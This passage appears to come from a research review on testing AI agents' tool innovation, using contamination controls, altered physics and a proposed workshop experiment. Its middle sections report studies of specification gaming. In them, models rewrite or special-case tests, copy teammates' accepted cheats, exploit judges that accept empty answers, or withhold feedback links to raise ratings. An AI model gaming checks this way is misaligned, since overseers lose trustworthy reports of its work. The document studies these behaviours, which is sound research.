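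When a model's training data are secret, researchers can sort test items by how common each use is. Qian and colleagues did this and found lower scores for rarer uses. A model is less likely to have recalled the rarest uses, but researchers can't rule it out, because the model might have learned a use from a single forum post. Equal scores on common and rare uses would be more convincing than a high average, which a model could get by recalling common uses.

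### New names and new rules

Changing the names in a problem is an easy control that can reveal when a model relies on familiar wording. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) replaced terms in a published set of logic puzzles, for example changing "animal" to "angel". Falcon3 10B, a small model, did significantly worse on the changed puzzles, which suggests that it had relied on the original wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no worse.

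However, a model may recognise a problem by its structure. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) disguised noughts and crosses as a number game. Two players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The nine numbers fit into a three-by-three grid in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so the two games are the same. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named the original game in 92 per cent of the summaries of its reasoning.

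When Rada and Lisý added 5 to every number, the model named the game 26 per cent of the time but still chose an optimal move 99 per cent of the time. It probably worked out many of those moves, although it could have recognised the game without naming it.

New properties are a stronger control than new names. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games for *Learn2Play Bench*, with hidden rules that they had not found in any existing game. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while working hard doesn't. The agents play each game five or ten times.

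These games also allow a check on prior knowledge. Kimi K3's scores rose by 16.9 points between the early and late attempts when it could read the full record of earlier attempts, but by only 0.3 points when it started each attempt with no memory of them. A model already trained on the rules would have scored well from the start and gained little from the record. Agents can also become good at these games. Claude Opus 5.5's peak scores averaged 80.1, compared with 84.3 for the best human play and 75.1 for the top five players.

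Inventing the rules means a model can't have memorized them, but the games are still set in offices and inns, and the models' training covered how text games usually work. Defeyter and German's invented sticks had the same limitation, because every child already knew that long, thin objects can be used to push things.

### Changing the physics

A tester can also make the familiar answer wrong. In a simulated version of the floating peanut task, for example, the peanut could sink in water and rise in sand. An agent that kept adding water would show that it was relying on what it had read. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) argues for this kind of test because a model that forces real physical laws onto an altered world reveals something about how it reasons.

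Zhao and colleagues paired each historical law with an altered version. With four observations, the nine models recovered between 18 and 67 per cent of the historical laws but none of the altered versions. Even when the models could choose their own experiments, the top score on the altered versions was 1.7 per cent. Zhao and colleagues think that familiarity with the historical laws kept the models from accepting the altered ones.

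Their easier task casts some doubt on that. It supplied a formula containing both laws, and the model had to work out which one applied. GPT-5.6 Sol identified 97 per cent of the altered laws and 98 per cent of the originals, so it could evidently accept an unfamiliar law once someone had written it down. The altered laws may just have been harder to find, because the alterations also added terms and interactions, and success required the exact equation. A fairer comparison would use equally complicated laws that don't contradict anything familiar.

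Other tests show that models can find laws they can't have learned from real physics. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 worlds with non-standard forces and told the models that the laws might differ from ours. The strongest of the 11 models passed about half of the worlds but consistently failed on those with hidden structure, such as unseen particles.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the altered-physics test closest to tool innovation in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* They placed 12 models in simulated rooms with balls and boxes, gave them no task, and let them build devices. In 14 of the 15 rooms, one law differed from ordinary physics. GPT-6 Astra discovered and properly supported the altered law in 16.7 per cent of its runs, and the other models never did. In one room, Astra built a flat pan to weigh two balls,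 then added walls when a ball drifted off.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 7 of 42 runs when it could build, but in only 2 (4.8 per cent) when it couldn't. This difference could be due to chance. The room with ordinary physics was a useful control, because a model that always reports something strange would seem perceptive in every other room. The judge rejected 36 per cent of the reports on this room for claiming altered laws or giving unsupported explanations, but it rejected none of GPT-6 Astra's.

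### The blicket detector

Developmental psychologists faced a milder version of this problem in studying how children discover causes. They used the blicket detector, a machine that lights up or plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Any one blicket activates the machine under a disjunctive rule, while a conjunctive rule requires all of them together. Yiu and colleagues point out that the machine and its vocabulary are new to children, so they can't rely on what their culture has taught them, as they could with a light switch.

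Yiu and colleagues (2023) described work in which four-year-olds experimented freely, found the blickets and used them to start the machine. Language models of the time, including versions of GPT and PaLM, struggled to work out the rule from descriptions of the children's tests. But the models had no chance to run their own tests, and adults also do worse without that chance. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) found that, under a conjunctive rule, 69 per cent of adults who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45 per cent of those who watched someone else's.

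Samiei and colleagues also let six models choose their own tests and renamed the blickets "nexioms" to limit prior knowledge. Four objects and two possible rules gave 32 possible explanations. The table counts only answers that got both the objects and the rule right.

| Who chose the tests | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
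| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult, so the 2023 results no longer describe what models can do. Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) found in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* that agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 always solved the standard task, so the researchers made it harder. After the agent had started the machine three times with a pair of objects, the rule changed without notice and a different object worked alone.

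The plain agent, with no added software to guide its reasoning, answered correctly in 96 of 110 runs. In 12 of its 14 failures, it stopped after the third success, before it could see signs of the change. When it kept testing, it was right in 79 of 81 runs. A harder second rule, which required three objects at once, lowered that figure to 80 per cent.

Two decades of papers describe the blicket detector, and *REASONING GYM* (2025) generates blicket problems for training models by reinforcement learning. A model can't know in advance which objects will work in a new run, because the computer reassigns them each time. But it may have practised testing objects singly and then in pairs, and renaming the objects wouldn't hide that this method is useful. If it succeeded that way, it would be using a learned procedure to discover a new fact.

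### Clever Hans and the opposite mistake

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn that researchers can credit a subject with an ability too readily or deny it because the test was unsuitable. Clever Hans, a horse famous in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic, but his owner was unconsciously cueing his answers. By contrast, dogs failed a test of tracking hidden objects because the container used to move the reward distracted them, and later tests suggest that they do have the ability.

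Both mistakes have happened with AI. Neural networks became so good at naming objects in photographs that they seemed to recognise objects as people do, but their accuracy collapsed when researchers made changes too small for a person to notice. The networks had been relying mostly on superficial features such as texture. Language models, by contrast, seemed unable to add large numbers, partly because they process text in chunks. "100" may be one unit, for example, which makes long sums awkward. Voudouris and colleagues report that the models did much better when researchers reduced this problem.

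A tool test can wrongly credit a model with inventing a solution if the model recalls it from a paper, as it might with the hook, or if the test gives it away, as when a game describes a leather belt as good for transmission. Controls against recall can cause the opposite mistake of underestimating the model. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to look for an altered law and gave it a clue, its success rate rose from 16.7 to 28.6 per cent, so some of its failures may reflect the lack of a goal. Testers who alter the physics or withhold the task should therefore also run an easier version to see whether the subject can do the rest of the job.

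### How new a solution has to be

Every human invention builds on something that came before. A child who bends a pipe cleaner into a hook has probably seen a coat peg, and Betty the crow belonged to a species that bends sticks in the wild. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that a minor variation on a problem in the training data might reasonably count as contamination, so a fair test needs more novelty. But however much novelty researchers require, they have to remember that people's scores on cognitive tests also depend heavily on prior exposure.

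One useful test of novelty is how much the solution differs from the closest thing the subject has encountered. A model that has read about the hook task and bends the pipe cleaner is repeating a known solution. If it has read only about the coat hanger and the keys, it is applying a known solution to new objects, which is roughly what many First Proof systems did with published proofs. If it knows only that wire bends and that hooks catch handles, and combines those facts, it has gone further beyond what it learned. Most children who pass the hook task are probably in that position, and psychologists call them innovators. Erdős Problem 728 was also solved with known methods, and its solution still counts as new.

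A solution is furthest from what a model has read when the useful property exists only in the test, as with a randomly chosen blicket or an altered law. When the training data is secret, an outside tester can be sure only in this case that the model had not read the particular answer. But such a test leaves out much of ordinary repurposing, which depends on knowing a great deal about real objects. For example, someone who turns a screw with a coin already knows how thin and hard coins are.

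## Specification gaming as the discovery of unintended affordances

A solution can also be new to an agent because the people who built its environment didn't know it was possible, so nobody could have written about it before the agent found it. The best-known example comes from a simulated game of hide-and-seek, whose designers wanted to see what agents would learn by competing.

### Six strategies for hide-and-seek

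In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues set one to three hiders against one to three seekers in an arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40 per cent of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. At each step after that, the hiders gained a point if they were all out of sight and lost a point if the seekers could see any of them, and the seekers' score was the reverse. Neither team earned points for touching the boxes or ramps.

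The agents learned by reinforcement learning, and their strategies appeared in this order:

1. The seekers chased, and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders moved boxes together or against walls and locked them to make a shelter.
3. After another 75 million games, the seekers pushed ramps up to the shelter and jumped in.
4. About 10 million games later, the hiders took the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there before building.
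5. After about 380 million games in all, the seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box from the ramp and rode it to the shelter.
6. The hiders locked all the boxes before building their shelter.

Seekers could ride boxes, which the team called box surfing, because of two features of the simulation. An agent moved by applying a force to itself, whether or not it was on the ground, and grabbing an object attached the agent to it. A seeker standing on a box could therefore grab the box, push itself forwards and take the box along.

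According to Quanta Magazine, Baker and colleagues had predicted the hiding, the chasing and the forts, but not box surfing. They had expected locking up the ramps to be the final stage. OpenAI, where most of them worked, acknowledged that the team hadn't known the environment allowed some of these strategies.

Box surfing was an unintended affordance. The first ride was tool innovation, but once the seekers had practised surfing as a strategy, it was learned tool use. They developed that strategy about 270 million games after the hiders began locking up the ramps.

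### Welcome and unwelcome surprises

Some hiders defeated the purpose of the game by taking a box as a shield and running far beyond the play area, which makes their trick specification gaming. They kept doing this until the researchers added a penalty for leaving the play area. Box surfing didn't defeat the game's purpose, because a seeker on a box is still looking for hiders.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues argue in *Specification gaming* (2020) that welcome and unwelcome surprises come from the same ingenuity and differ in how well the designer specified the task. Their example of a welcome surprise is Move 37, an unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo that proved pivotal in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. Their example of an unwelcome one is a robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so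 it turned the red block upside down.

Krakovna and colleagues' list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, also includes a robot arm that had to slide a block to a target position on a table but moved the table instead. The block's position was a reasonable measure of success, unlike the poor measure that the Lego robot exploited, but the designers had apparently assumed that the table would stay put.

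A list of contributed examples can't show how common specification gaming is, because people contribute the examples that surprised them. Measuring its frequency requires tasks in which the experimenter knows what gaming would look like.

### Tests that an honest agent must fail

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests that check the code in existing programming tasks, so that no correct program could pass. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong answer, such as 5 where the task description requires 4. In the "conflicting" version, one test expects 4 and another expects 5 for the same input. The models had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. Any model that passed must therefore have broken its instructions.

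GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, which has realistic jobs involving many files, and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. It passed 2.9 per cent of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, which has shorter, self-contained problems. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by rewriting the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that detected a test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

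Some of these cheats depended on an affordance that the researchers could remove. Making the test files read-only was especially effective against Claude Opus 4.1, which had relied on editing them. Other kinds of cheating remained possible. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero but also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks.

Changing the instructions could have just as large an effect. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time with a loosely worded prompt and 1 per cent of the time with the strictest one. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, its rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent when it could flag the problem for a person and leave the task. That option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. These changes didn't take away GPT-5's ability to cheat, so they must have made it less willing. By contrast, telling children that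 they could make something had little effect on their performance in the hook task.

### Seeing a teammate cheat

The models in ImpossibleBench date from 2025. Vaid (2026) used the same kind of task with newer models in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. ("Reward hacking" is another common name for specification gaming.) Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The rules prohibited agents from bypassing the tests or tailoring their code to particular test inputs, and required them to abort and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

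Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Other agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check had labelled each submission "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work.

Showing an agent an accepted cheat resembles a demonstration control, because the agent sees a solution that works. But the example shows both how to cheat and that the system will allow it, so an agent that then cheats may already have had the idea. Further experiments help to separate the effect of learning the method from the effect of learning that it is allowed.

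| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No cheat, and nothing about acceptance | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| A statement that code passing the tests is accepted, but no cheat | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A teammate's cheat, but nothing about acceptance | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| A teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", and the statement | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The comparison is approximate because these figures come from three experiments and the agents in the second row worked alone. Telling agents in one sentence how the check worked raised cheating to 44 per cent, even without an example to copy, so many agents that behaved honestly could evidently have found a cheat. Seeing a teammate's cheat with no sign of approval also had a large effect. The agents may have learned a method from it or taken it as permission.

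None of this shows that the agents invented an exploit. Those that saw a cheat were using a known exploit, although in the first experiment every agent that cheated wrote its own code, much as the male cockatoos found their own way of getting the nut after watching Figaro. Even the agents that had seen no cheat may have learned the trick in training, since fitting a program to its tests is an old trick and ImpossibleBench had described it a year earlier.

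Exploits also spread outside Vaid's setup. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that agents built on small open models could pass a cheating strategy to agents built on stronger commercial models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real incident in which agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. The agents that used the exploits would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the board influenced them. Vaid avoided this problem by controlling what each agent saw.

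### Does skill at repurposing predict gaming?

Repurposing tests may bear on specification gaming because, to game a task, an agent must find an affordance that the designer overlooked, recognise that using it would raise the score, and choose to use it. An agent that is good at finding new uses for objects should therefore be better equipped to game a task, provided that the skill carries over from household objects to software.

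### Finding the affordance

An agent that already knows an exploit doesn't have to discover one. During training, an agent may also come to exploit a flaw simply because it occasionally does something that the flaw rewards. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this by training a small language model on maths problems, with another language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept empty answers, such as the words "Thought process:" and nothing else. Lyu and colleagues gave each type of empty answer a score:

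r = p × f

Here p is how often the model produces that answer before training, and f is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. The model gave 256 answers per training step, so the expected number of rewards from that type was initially 256r per step. In all 12 main runs in which the model came to exploit the judge, it first exploited the type with the highest r. This was also the type that the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs.

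Lyu and colleagues had to teach the model to give these empty answers by fine-tuning it on examples. Before that, only 19 of its 174,760 responses were of any of the 14 types they studied, and without those examples, it exploited none of the types in 300 training steps. So besides a flaw in the judge, gaming required the model to produce the right kind of empty answer often enough for training to reinforce it. A repurposing test might help predict this kind of gaming if models that do well on it also try more unusual actions during training, but that would need testing.

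A model's ability to find exploits is easier to measure when researchers ask for them, because reluctance to use them should then have little effect. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit in which researchers told three models to pass 1,860 computer tasks without really solving them. The models couldn't see the code that checked their work, but between them they found a shortcut in 409 tasks (22 per cent). The other tasks may still have shortcuts that these models missed.

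### Recognising that it raises the score

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto et al., 2026) examined whether agents recognise a shortcut when they use one. It gave seven agents data-analysis tasks with planted shortcuts that they were free to ignore. In one task, the agent had to predict a value for each record, but records from the same source, such as a person or device, appeared in both the training data and the public test. The agent could look up earlier values from that source instead of learning a pattern that would work for new sources. A hidden test with new sources showed which it had done.

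The judges, which were also language models, classed 57 per cent of runs as gaming. That figure includes runs whose prompt asked only for the best score, so looking up earlier values broke no explicit rule. When the prompt warned against such shortcuts, the rate was still 54 per cent.

Six of the seven agents showed that they were aware of the shortcut in the large majority of their gaming runs, by describing it or questioning whether it was valid. The other, Kimi K2.5, showed no awareness in 47 per cent of its gaming runs, though it may have noticed the shortcut without writing that down. But an agent trained on a flawed reward doesn't need to recognise the flaw. Reward can reinforce a robot's flipping of a Lego block whether or not the robot represents why flipping is rewarded. The premise therefore applies to an agent that works out an exploit during a task, but not to one that has learned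 the exploit through reward.

### Choosing to use it

A model can know what an evaluator will accept without exploiting it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured knowledge and exploitation separately and found that a model's safety behaviour can partly stop it from acting on what it knows. Claude Opus 5.5 is a clearer example. Vaid showed it an accepted cheat in 84 cases, and it reported the faulty test every time. It could see a working method and evidence that the check would accept it, so it could almost certainly have cheated. Vaid warns that this may not hold in other settings, because Hu and colleagues found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

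A model can also avoid gaming by mistake. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested models in small worlds drawn with text characters. In one, a tile marked "I" could interrupt the agent, and a hidden score measured whether the agent tried to avoid interruption. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent score because it misidentified the tile as an item to collect and walked onto it. A low rate of gaming may therefore reflect refusal, inability or misunderstanding, and experimenters have to examine what the agent did to tell which.

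*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), by contrast, uses eight settings, some of them built so that gaming requires little skill. In one, a customer-service agent could improve its ratings by not sending the feedback link to angry customers. All the leading models tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings, Grok 4 most often and the Claude models least. Where almost any model could carry out the exploit, these differences probably reflect willingness more than ability.

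*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the wider evidence. Its main uncertainty is whether models would behave this way in natural conditions, since researchers have already shown that they can. A repurposing score measures only ability, so at best it could suggest what an agent might find if it searched.

### From household objects to software

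There seems to be no published study that tested the same models on both repurposing and specification gaming and compared the results. Existing scores cannot be combined to make this comparison, because none of the ten models in Qian and colleagues' CreativityBench was among the eight in ImpossibleBench. The claim that skill with physical objects carries over to finding exploits in software is therefore untested.

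The hide-and-seek agents offer one reason for doubt. Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks in the same simulator, with the same kinds of objects and controls. On three tasks, they did slightly better than agents trained from scratch. But they were slightly slower to learn to build a shelter around a cylinder than agents that had never played hide-and-seek, although they had built shelters in millions of games. Baker and colleagues think the skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse easily. However, these were small neural networks trained on a single game, and a language model trained on a wide range of text may transfer skills better.

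There is better evidence that gaming carries over between tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. For some of the models, this training used mainly maths and coding problems. In every pair, the trained model gamed more often, by 32 to 170 per cent. On average, the rate rose by 301 per cent in the coding settings and by 43 per cent in the others. Some of this increase may come from greater skill, because the untrained models had trouble getting far enough in the more complicated settings to game them. But the comparison doesn't show that skill with physical objects contributed.

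A link between specification gaming and creative tool repurposing is still plausible, because editing a test file and using a box of tacks as a platform both require the solver to look past an object's usual role. But using the box requires knowledge of shapes and materials, while editing the test file requires knowledge of programming. Even abilities that look much more alike can be separate. In children, for example, the ability to list uses for an object seems to be separate from the ability to make a hook.

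## A worked design for testing AI agents

A researcher could combine the controls from experiments with children, birds and apes in a single test for AI agents. In one design, an agent in a simulated workshop has to get a small capsule out of a tube. The only planned way to do it is with dorrin cord, an invented material whose stated purpose is to show whether soil is damp. The cord is normally limp, but it stiffens while a certain device is running, and the agent can then use it to push the capsule out. Gjerde and colleagues warn that models may solve problems about familiar objects by retrieving memorised uses. Dorrin cord can't be in any model's training data before someone publishes the test, although every model will have learned that long, stiff things are good for pushing.

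### The workshop

The tube is 60 centimetres long and open at both ends, with the capsule in the middle. The agent's gripper is too wide to go inside. Eight objects and four switches are within reach. The switches turn on a buzzer, a fan, a heater and a red light, one at a time. For each episode (one full attempt), the simulator randomly selects which device stiffens the cord.

Some of the other objects should almost work. In *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) made a version of CreativityBench with pictures. Some of its distractors could do a similar job but lacked one decisive property, while others merely belonged in the scene. Even the best models scored below 25 per cent. In the workshop, a stiff rod is too short and a long ribbon never stiffens, while a sponge and a jar merely belong in the scene. Two of the distractors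 are also invented materials, so an odd name doesn't give the answer away.

The agent receives everything as text, because a model could otherwise fail just by misreading a picture. An inventory lists each object's length and purpose. After each action, the simulator describes what the agent is holding, what has changed and how many actions remain. The agent can inspect an object, take it, put it down, insert it into something, push, pull, press a switch, or stop and send a message. Software works out the movements, so the agent can't fail by controlling them badly.

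The simulator should log an agent's observations separately from its actions. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a physics puzzle, Interphyre, in which some of the agent's tools measure the scene without changing it, and others place a ball and run the simulation. Separate records let a researcher distinguish an agent that examined the cord but never tried it from one that pushed objects into the tube without examining them.

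The instructions give the goal and tell the agent that it may use any of the objects, but they don't mention a trick. *CheeseBench* (2026), which turns published rodent experiments into tests for language models, gives less guidance, with only a numerical reward as feedback. That would be too little here, because an agent could fail simply because it didn't know what to fetch.

The agent can take up to 40 actions. The shortest solution takes six: take the cord, press the right switch, insert the cord, push, put the cord down and take the capsule. An agent that picked up every object in turn and tried it with all four switches would need 48 actions, so the limit allows plenty of experiments but not an exhaustive search. *PhysGym* (2025), a set of 97 simulated physics problems, likewise lets the tester cap the number of experiments and vary how much a model knows beforehand. Any cap will count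 some slow solvers as failures, as a ten-minute limit would have done with Dahi the orangutan, so the tester should also run some episodes with 120 actions.

The main score is 1 if the agent uses the cord to get the capsule out within the limit, and 0 otherwise. The log also records whether the cord ever stiffened in the agent's grip and whether the agent then put it into the tube. These steps need separate scores because an agent can get one right and miss the next, as the models in CreativityBench did when they chose the right object but the wrong part. Software can do all of this scoring without a person or another model as judge. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted exploits in text games and had the program flag each use automatically.

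The designers should also run a search program to look for other solutions, though they will probably still miss some. For example, an agent might push the capsule out by feeding the short rod and several small objects into the tube, one behind another. The designers should log this as an unintended affordance, separate from both failure and the planned solution.

### What each condition rules out

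In the hook task, children see the demonstration only after they have failed. Someone testing an AI agent can instead start every condition with a fresh copy of the agent. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) counts this as an advantage of experiments on language models, because clearing the model's context stops one trial from influencing the next.

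| Condition | What the agent meets | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made tool | A stiff rod of the right length beside the cord | The agent misunderstands the goal or can't work the controls |
| Unaided | The standard workshop | None alone; the other conditions help to explain this result |
| Demonstration | A record of another agent solving the same workshop | The agent can't carry out the solution |
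| Properties first | Ten actions with the cord and switches, with no tube in the room | The agent doesn't know that the cord can stiffen |
| Function shown | A record of a worker testing soil with the cord | Seeing the usual function gets in the way (compare with "function hidden") |
| Function hidden | No purpose in the inventory, and an equally long record of a worker sweeping the floor | As above |
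| Tool not needed | The capsule at the mouth of the tube, within reach | The agent puts cords into tubes out of habit |
| Random actions | A program that picks permitted actions at random | Luck |

In the properties-first condition, the simulator turns on the right device after the tenth action if the agent hasn't found it. Every agent therefore sees the cord stiffen without seeing it push anything. This distinguishes failing to discover the property from failing to think of a use for it, which look the same in the standard workshop.

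The "tool not needed" condition could be paired with one in which the capsule sits in a locked glass case. The cord would be useless there, as water was to the chimpanzees when the peanut lay on a platform, and the agent should stop and report the problem. Yang and colleagues also let their models decide whether an investigation needed a tool.

The tester has to run the random program, because a quick calculation would underestimate its chance of success. If the agent had 15 permitted actions at each turn, the chance of picking the right six in a row would be about 1 in 11 million. But 40 attempts leave room for useless actions between the right ones.

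### Not finding the use, or declining it

An agent that doesn't use the cord may not have thought of pushing with it, or it may have thought of it and decided that a moisture gauge isn't meant for poking into tubes. Two more versions of the unaided condition help separate inability from unwillingness. In one, the instructions add that the agent may use objects in ways the inventory doesn't list. In the other, the agent is told to use objects only for their listed purposes, and to stop and explain if that makes the task impossible.

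If permission raises the success rate, some agents were probably holding back, but the permission sentence also hints that an unlisted use exists. The ban gives much the same hint, so the agents' messages under the ban are informative. An agent that stops and writes that the stiff cord would reach the capsule, but that the rules forbid it, has found the use and declined it. If an agent says only that the task is impossible, the tester can reset the workshop, lift the ban and allow six more actions, which is just enough for an agent that already knows which switch to press. Giving fresh copies only six actions would show how often an agent succeeds by guessing.

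The permission given to the agent must not describe the use being tested. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two small models on arithmetic puzzles with a prompt that explained how to override the program checking their answers. The models did so nearly every time, but almost never after the explanation was removed. Such a prompt supplies the method as well as apparent permission to use it.

Forbidding exploits won't necessarily stop every agent from using them. Roth and colleagues tested five models on three puzzle games under three conditions, in which they gave only the rules, told the models to follow them, or forbade exploits. Cheating fell with each stricter instruction but never disappeared. The effect of an instruction also depends on the model. In BAITBENCH, Prasad and colleagues found that a warning against shortcuts cut GPT-5.4's rate of gaming from 62 to 38 per cent, while DeepSeek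 V4 Pro's rate was 51 per cent without the warning and 59 per cent with it. The tester therefore needs to run every version with every model rather than apply one correction to all of them.

### Working out the numbers

The following results are invented, with 200 episodes in each condition.

| Condition | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Ready-made tool | 194 got the capsule (97%) |
| Demonstration | 176 got it (88%) |
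| Properties first | 124 got it (62%) |
| Function hidden | 82 got it (41%) |
| Unaided, unlisted uses allowed | 72 got it (36%) |
| Unaided | 60 got it (30%) |
| Function shown | 48 got it (24%) |
| Unaided, unlisted uses forbidden | 8 used the cord anyway (4%) |
| Tool not needed | 6 used the cord anyway (3%) |
| Random actions | 2 got it (1%) |

The gap between demonstration and unaided success is 58 percentage points. To see how far chance could have shifted it, the tester needs the standard error of each rate, a measure of how much the rate would typically vary if someone repeated the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a success rate p over n independent episodes:

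standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the demonstration condition, this is √(0.88 × 0.12/200) = 0.0230. For the unaided condition, it is √(0.30 × 0.70/200) = 0.0324. The standard error of the difference combines the two:

√(0.0230² + 0.0324²) = 0.0397

A 95 per cent interval extends 7.8 points (1.96 standard errors) either way, so it runs from about 50 to 66 points. An agent with these results can usually carry out the solution but usually doesn't find it.

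Comparing the other conditions in the same way suggests why. Knowing the cord's properties raises success by 32 points (interval 23 to 41), so more than half of the 58-point gap comes from not knowing that the cord stiffens. The fixedness effect, which is the function-hidden success rate minus the function-shown rate, is 17 points (8 to 26). Permission adds 6 points (−3 to 15), which is compatible with no effect, and even 15 points would account for only a small part of the 70 per cent of unaided episodes that failed.

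If each condition uses the same 200 workshops, the tester can compare results workshop by workshop. Miller recommends this because some items are harder for everyone, and pairing removes that source of noise. If the correlation between the two sets of results were 0.2, an invented figure, the interval for the main gap would narrow slightly, to between 51 and 65 points.

Ten conditions give 45 possible pairs, and a few of those would probably differ by chance. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers to register one or a few main comparisons in advance and treat the rest as exploratory. As another safeguard, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, where there is no true difference. Running the unaided condition twice would provide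 the same check here. If the two runs kept differing by more than chance allows, the procedure would be faulty.

### Two hundred episodes, one subject

Testing one crow 200 times provides less evidence about crows in general than testing 200 crows. Lin's *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) makes a similar point about language models. Fresh runs with the same prompt may be independent samples of what one model does, but they all come from the same network with the same training history. Treating them as separate participants, a mistake Lin calls pseudoreplication, produces intervals that are too narrow for any claim about models in general.

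The interval of 50 to 66 points therefore applies to one version of one model in workshops of this kind. Another 2,000 episodes would narrow it but wouldn't show how a different model performs. Testing several models helps, but the models aren't fully independent because their developers train them on much of the same text. If a study tests fewer than about five models, Lin recommends describing their results without generalising to others. Providers update models without notice, so the tester should record the exact version and the date.

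The workshops raise a similar problem. Changing the length of the tubes doesn't change the kind of task, and a model might happen to be good or bad at pushing things out of tubes. The test therefore needs several task families in which invented materials do quite different jobs, such as raising a weight, bridging a gap or holding a gate open.

Rates of specification gaming can depend heavily on the task. In tests by Roth and colleagues, GLM-5.1 read an opponent's secret instructions in 60 per cent of runs but tampered with them in 6 per cent. In BAITBENCH, agents gamed the task in 82.5 per cent of runs in one task family and 16.3 per cent in another.

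Spreading the 200 workshops over ten families of 20 would reveal such differences, but episodes within a family may not be independent. An agent that solved every workshop in three families and none in the other seven would score 30 per cent. Treating its 200 episodes as independent gives an interval of about 24 to 36 per cent. But because every result within a family is the same, n is really 10, and the same formula gives roughly 2 to 58 per cent. Real results would usually fall between these extremes. When Miller analysed real models' answers to a reading test with several questions on each passage, allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error.

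### What a pass shows about process

An agent that passes unaided has found a use that nobody showed it, but it could have done so by planning or by trial and error. In *Insightful artificial intelligence*, Halina (2021) examines the Go program AlphaGo by the standards that psychologists apply to animals. Those standards emphasise mental scenario building, which means working through possible actions before taking any, and domain-general understanding, which means knowledge of properties such as weight and rigidity that carries over to new situations.

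Halina argues that AlphaGo has something like the first ability. Before each move, it builds a tree of possible continuations. One neural network picks out promising moves. It was trained on 160,000 games between human professionals, then on games against earlier versions of itself. A second network estimates the chance of winning from a given position. The program also plays simulated games to the end. During the search it favours moves it has seldom examined, so it can go beyond what it learned in training. When the search ends, it plays the move it has examined most often.

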